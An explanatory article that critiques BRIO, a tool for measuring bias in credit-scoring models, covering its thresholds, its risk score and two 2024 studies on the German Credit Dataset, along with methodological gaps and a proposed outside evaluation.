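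If BRIO finds a difference between men and women, it can repeat the comparison among people with, say, the same credit history. If the difference disappears, it may have a legitimate explanation. By default, the tool ignores subgroups with fewer than 30 people.

Neither comparison checks predictions about individuals against the truth. Buda and colleagues give the example of a credit system that refuses everyone. FreqVsFreq would give a distance of zero between any two groups, even though the system is useless.

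### BRIO's thresholds

Users can set the threshold themselves or let BRIO calculate it. The automatic threshold always lies between 0.005 and 0.05. If the user asks for high rigour, it lies in the lower half of this range, up to 0.0275, and otherwise in the upper half. Within each half it becomes stricter as the number of groups and the number of people increase:

ε = (n_C × n_D) × m + (1 − n_C × n_D) × M

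Here n_C is the number of groups, n_D the number of people, and m and M the lower and upper ends of the chosen half. The formula makes sense only if the product n_C × n_D lies between 0 and 1. With two groups and 1,000 people, the raw counts would give a threshold of about −45, so the software presumably rescales them first.

Coraglia, D’Asaro and colleagues justify the stricter threshold for large groups on the grounds that large samples give more precise statistics. This is a reason to expect smaller chance differences, but it doesn't show which differences are acceptable. The range also doesn't reflect how much small groups vary by chance. Suppose a model labels each person "will default" at random with a probability of 30%, and a tester compares 50 men with 50 women. The shares given that label will differ by more than 0.05 almost 60% of the time, so a test of total variation would usually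 report bias even at the loosest setting.

The same threshold is much more lenient for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If a model predicts default for 18% of one group and 41% of another, the total variation is 0.23, which fails at a threshold of 0.05. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, with the base-2 logarithms that BRIO uses, is 0.047, which passes. Shares of 26.5% and 33.5% would pass even at the strictest automatic threshold. The 2023 paper notes that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is less sensitive and suggests it for preliminary analyses, but both credit-scoring studies use it for their main comparison between groups.

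### From failed tests to a risk score

BRIO also combines failed tests into a score. The method appears in Coraglia, Genco and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool*. Each attribute gets a "hazard", which adds up the following product over all the groups and subgroups where the test failed:

q × ∛ε × ∛e × w

In this formula, q is the share of all people the comparison covers, ε is the threshold, and e is the amount by which the divergence exceeds ε. The weight w depends on whether the user cares more about broad groups or about similar individuals. The overall risk is the average of the hazards.

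The cube roots make the score change abruptly near the threshold. Suppose a comparison covers everyone, the weight is 1 and the threshold is 0.020. A divergence of 0.020 gives a hazard of zero, and a divergence of 0.021 gives 0.027. The hazard doesn't double from there until the divergence reaches about 0.028. A hazard of zero therefore doesn't mean that two groups get equal treatment, and a rise from zero may reflect only a small change in divergence.

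### The June 2024 credit study

Coraglia, Genco and colleagues tested BRIO on the German Credit Dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 borrowers with 20 facts about each and a label for whether they defaulted. They trained a scorecard, a model that gives points for each fact and adds them up. It ranked a random good payer above a random bad one about 80% of the time. They counted a score of 550 or more as good.

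The sensitive attributes were gender, age in four groups, and whether the borrower was a foreign worker, which the study also calls nationality. The study repeated the comparisons within subgroups based on six financial facts, including savings and credit history. It used the Jensen-Shannon divergence with high rigour, first on the default labels and then on the model's predictions, so that the labels served as the reference for deciding whether the model had added bias.

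Some tests failed for all three attributes, in both the labels and the predictions. The hazard was higher in the predictions than in the labels for gender (by 37%) and age (by 53%), but lower for nationality (by 32%). The overall risk rose only slightly, from 0.00566 to 0.00584, and the researchers concluded that the model was generally fair and added no significant bias.

The overall figure supports this conclusion only because the fall for nationality offset the increases in the other two. The improvement for foreign workers does not help a young applicant. The nationality result is also the least reliable of the three, since the software warned that some groups were empty. The researchers report that the change for age was more pronounced, and this finding deserves more weight than the average.

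They also estimated the lender's profit at different score cut-offs. Neither profit nor unfairness consistently rose or fell with the cut-off, and about 620 seemed to balance the two well. A lender would want to check this on new applicants, because a cut-off chosen from 1,000 past cases may partly reflect chance.

### The November 2024 credit study

Buda, Coraglia and colleagues used the same dataset and another scorecard to illustrate a chain with three links. The first runs from the German population to the training sample, the second from the training data to the test data, and the third from the true labels to the model's predictions.

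For the first link they used FreqVsRef, with German population statistics for 2024 as the reference.

| Group | Germany in 2024 | Training sample |
|---|---|---|
| Aged under 25 | 24.2% | 15% |
| Aged 25 to 39 | 19.2% | 54% |
| Aged 40 to 59 | 26.8% | 26% |
| Aged 60 or over | 29.9% | 5% |
| Women | 50.7% | 30% |
| Single people | 45.5% | 54% |

All three attributes failed, with reported divergences of 0.3812 for age, 0.1005 for gender and 0.0300 for marital status. The shares in the table don't reproduce these values exactly, but they give the same order. The share of people aged 40 to 59 is almost right, although the study describes them as greatly under-represented. The largest gaps are for people aged 25 to 39, who are almost three times as common as they should be, and people over 60.

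Germany's 2024 population is a poor reference for this purpose. The borrowers' data date from 1973 to 1975, and the population figures for people under 25 include children, who can't apply for loans. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch in dates and set it aside because they wanted to demonstrate a method, but it means we can't interpret the result as a measure of bad sampling. The total variation distance between the sample's age distribution and the reference is 0.35. If the distance between 1970s borrowers and the reference were 0.30, the sample could be only 0.05 from the population it came from. Quaresmini and Primiero (2023) make a related point in *Data quality dimensions for fair AI*, warning that bias can emerge as societies change.

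The study discusses the second link but reports no measurement for it. For the third link, the researchers ran FreqVsFreq on the labels and on the predictions, again with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and high rigour. Their age groups differed from those in the June study, and they formed subgroups from only two financial facts, credit history and the presence of guarantors or other debtors. The table gives the hazards from both studies.

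| Attribute | June, labels | June, predictions | November, labels | November, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.00165 | 0.00226 | 0 | 0.1673 |
| Age | 0.00617 | 0.00946 | 0.0512 | 0.1480 |
| Nationality | 0.01054 | 0.00720 | not tested | not tested |
| Marital status | not tested | not tested | 0 | 0.1673 |

In the November study, only age failed in the labels, but age, gender and marital status all failed in the predictions. The hazard for age rose by 189%. The hazards for gender and marital status started at zero, so the researchers could not calculate a percentage increase, and they concluded that the model had introduced a new bias. The results for gender and marital status are almost the same, because none of the women in the dataset is single.

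According to the June study, however, the labels already contained some gender bias, and the model increased it by about a third. Both studies analysed the same borrowers with the same distance and rigour setting. The June study's extra subgroups may explain why it found failures that the November study missed. The hazard for gender in the predictions also differs between the studies by a factor of 74. Whether a model is found to introduce a bias or increase an existing one can therefore depend on settings unrelated to the model.

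### What amplification leaves open

BRIO can still help a developer narrow down the source of a problem. If the predictions differ much more between age groups than the labels do, more accurate labels are unlikely to solve the problem, and the developer should examine the model and the score cut-off.

An increase at this link may come from the cut-off alone. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another will default, and the records contain nothing else that helps predict who will. A model that gives each person their group's default rate is perfectly calibrated. But a lender that wants as few wrong labels as possible has to label everyone in the first group "will repay" and everyone in the second "will default". The difference between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 100, although the model has learned nothing false. Giving applicants their probabilities instead of labels would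 leave the difference at 10 points.

The November study doesn't measure the whole chain either. Its first link compares shares of people using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, while its third compares hazards, which combine failed tests about predicted defaults. These numbers measure different things, so we can't add them or put limits on their total. The study calls how to aggregate the links a major open question. A study that tracked one quantity with one metric, such as the total variation in default rates by age, could apply the triangle inequality directly. Neither study covers the ideal distribution at the start of the miscomputation chain or the user at its end.

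BRIO's developers first tested it, in the 2023 paper, on credit-card data from Taiwan with three models of varying quality. Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues report that the simplest model produced the smallest difference between men and women, and suggest that stronger models tend to produce more skewed predictions. But the total variation they print is 0.0278 for the simplest model and 0.0138 for the strongest, so either the numbers or the interpretation must be wrong. Comparing men and women with the same payment record was more useful, and showed that the differences varied considerably between subgroups. Such differences can offset each other in an overall comparison, as the departures in a chain can.

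By July 2025, the tool's developer was MIRAI, a company Primiero co-founded. LUCI Lab describes MIRAI as a spin-off from the research project. Primiero presented the tool that month at a seminar announced on Politecnico di Torino's *BRIO* page. The version he presented lists every attribute and combination of attributes that violates a target distribution, and can feed these results into the risk score. *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (2026) cites another study by group members, *Assessing the risk of discrimination with BRIO*, which also concerns finance.

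People involved in BRIO produced all these studies, and outsiders seem not to have published any evaluation of it. A good evaluation would add a known bias to otherwise fair data, for example by changing the predictions for 5% of the women from "will repay" to "will default", and count how often BRIO detects it. Running BRIO on the unaltered data would show how often it raises a false alarm.
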